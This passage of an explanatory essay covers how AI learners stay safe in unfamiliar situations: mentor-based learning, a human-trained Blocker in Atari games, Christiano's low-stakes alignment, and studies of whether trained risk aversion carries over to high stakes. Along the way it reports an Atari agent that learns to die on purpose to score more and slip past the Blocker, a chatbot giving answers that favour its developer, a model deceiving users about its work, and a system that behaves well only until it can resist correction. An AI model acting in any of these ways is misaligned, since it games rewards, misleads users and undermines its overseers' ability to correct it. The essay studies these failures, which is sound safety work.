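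The theory also assumes that the learner observes everything relevant and measures distances perfectly. Real systems often fail to notice that something has changed. *Generalization and caution agenda* cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which networks trained on one hospital's X-rays to detect pneumonia did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A learner that mistook the new X-rays for familiar ones would not ask for help when it needed to.

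The mentor must also be reliable and answer in time. A software agent can wait for an answer before it sends a payment, but a self-driving car at motorway speed often can't. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if there is no mentor for it who is almost always safe.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act. Acting earns a reward of at most 1 but can lead to a loss of any size. Declining earns 0 and reveals nothing about what acting would have done, which is much the same limitation that shadow mode has. If situations can be extreme enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the learner has no safe way to learn. Their algorithm therefore acts only in fairly familiar situations, and stops acting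 where the evidence shows that it does harm. This works only if an existing policy is already good in familiar situations.

### Blocking disasters in Atari games

A mentor can also watch the learner and block its worst actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent chose a disastrous action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over while the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

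The dangerous proposals came from the learner's own policy, so the training data were on-policy, but the blocked actions never took effect. This required work from the two researchers who watched the learner.

| Game | Outcome to prevent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No disasters |
| Space Invaders | Player shoots its own defensive barriers | No disasters |
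| Road Runner | Player loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Road Runner was harder because an agent could score more by dying at the right moment. It then replayed part of the first level, where points were easier to get than on the second. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to stop this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

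The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. At that rate, if deaths were independent, the agent would still have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

Agents that received a large penalty for each disaster but were not blocked kept causing disasters, although less often. In Pong this happened because the agent forgot to avoid them. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a disastrous action at a dangerous moment varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent as training continued. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently. In Pong it also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

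The labour needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted disaster and the number of attempted disasters needed to train the Blocker. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a disaster only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the labour would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where agents take much longer to reach all the dangerous places.

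These games were also a fairly easy test, because a person could prevent each disaster at the last moment without being good at the game. Stepping in at the last moment doesn't work when the fatal error came hundreds of frames earlier, as it often does when a player loses a point in Pong. Later work in robotics automates more of the supervisor's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to hand control back, while a person remains as a backup.

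### Keeping every decision small

Another approach is to limit the harm that any single decision can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system must also be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources before developers can respond.

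Developers then don't have to anticipate every unfamiliar situation. When conditions change, the system performs badly for a while, then adapts once developers retrain it on its recent decisions. The mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm in total.

Christiano makes this precise with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can matter if the system behaves well ever afterwards, which makes it a close relative of DAgger's u. The second, k, is the number of decisions before training catches up. The aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of

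ρ k √T.

Suppose one decision can cost at most $1, training lags by 100 decisions, and the system makes a million decisions. Ignoring the constant, the limit is $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. After 100 million decisions, the limit per decision falls to 1 cent. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the limit after a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too high to offer any protection.

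The usual proof of such a limit doesn't cover neural networks, though Christiano expects them to behave similarly. In practice, k also depends on how quickly developers notice mistakes. OpenAI took at least 67 days to find the wallet payment. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would make at least 67,000 in that time.

Retraining also needs a good measure of which decisions were bad. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through a thousand tiny changes, none of which people understand. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Trial without Error*, describes a possible example. When users asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in its developer, Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. One slightly biased answer does little harm, but users can't see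 the bias, and millions of such answers could influence a market.

A commenter on Christiano's essay argues that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a reason to doubt this. It describes current models as pursuing something like apparent success at their tasks, and says poor reinforcement learning is probably the main cause. If graders reward work that only looks right, retraining on more of their grades will reinforce the problem.

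### Does good behaviour carry over to high stakes?

Even if retraining works at low stakes, the resulting behaviour may not last when the stakes rise, because the system might behave well only while its developers can still correct it. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* makes this point as satire. When a man tells a demon that he would obey while weak and revolt once strong, the demon hits him for thinking so and declares the problem solved.

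The objection doesn't require a scheming system. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps competence carry over to new situations more than it helps good values do so.

Christiano's argument covers only the low-stakes case, and he treats catastrophes as a separate problem. His defenders could reply that developers can often keep the stakes low by limiting what a system may spend, delete or send, and requiring approval for anything beyond those limits. This protects people as long as the limits hold, but developers also give up whatever the system could achieve with wider powers.

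One reply to the satire is that AI errors may be more like faults in aeroplanes, which are random and unrelated, so engineers can find and fix them one at a time. Some errors do fit that description, but it fits less well when a model regularly deceives users about its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Such deception doesn't show that a model is waiting for a chance to revolt, however.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' willingness to take risks changes with the stakes. Models chose between a sure sum and a gamble with an even chance of paying 50 per cent less or 50 per cent more than its average payoff, which was raised from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent of the average for certainty at $10 and roughly 15 per cent at $10 million, so they would accept about $8.5 million instead of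 an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The share rose from 10 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly changed for two smaller models.

The four models became more cautious, which is the safer direction for many purposes. But a developer who had tested them only at $10 would have wrongly predicted their behaviour at $10 million. The bets were also hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about hypothetical bets may not predict what an agent does when it can act.

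Other researchers are trying to train caution at low stakes that carries over to high stakes. A misaligned system that dislikes risk might prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on rebellion. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) assume that developers can feasibly train this preference only on low-stakes gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, they trained models on prizes of up to $100 and tested them on vastly larger ones. One small model chose the cooperative option in about 2 per cent of the most extreme cases before training on worked examples, and in 70 per cent afterwards. A 30 per cent failure rate is still far too high for a decision nobody can reverse. In a discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, one of the researchers behind the idea doubts that anyone can be confident that any safety property will carry over in this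 way.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach models caution as a character trait. They wrote a description of a risk-averse agent and used on-policy distillation to train models to behave as if the description were always in their context. The description specified a degree of caution at which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth the same as a sure $38.

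They then changed the format of the questions, for example by asking the model to act through a software tool. Two Qwen models trained on the character description chose the suitably cautious action 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on low-stakes gambles. On two Gemma models, the direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model trained on the character description also turned down good bets. The character training had used situations with varied stakes, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new formats than of transfer from low stakes to high.

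Developers could instead release the system in stages, raising the stakes at each one. This should work reasonably well if behaviour changes smoothly, as it roughly did in the betting experiment. It would fail with a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, because every earlier stage would look reassuring and the first bad result would come too late to correct the system.
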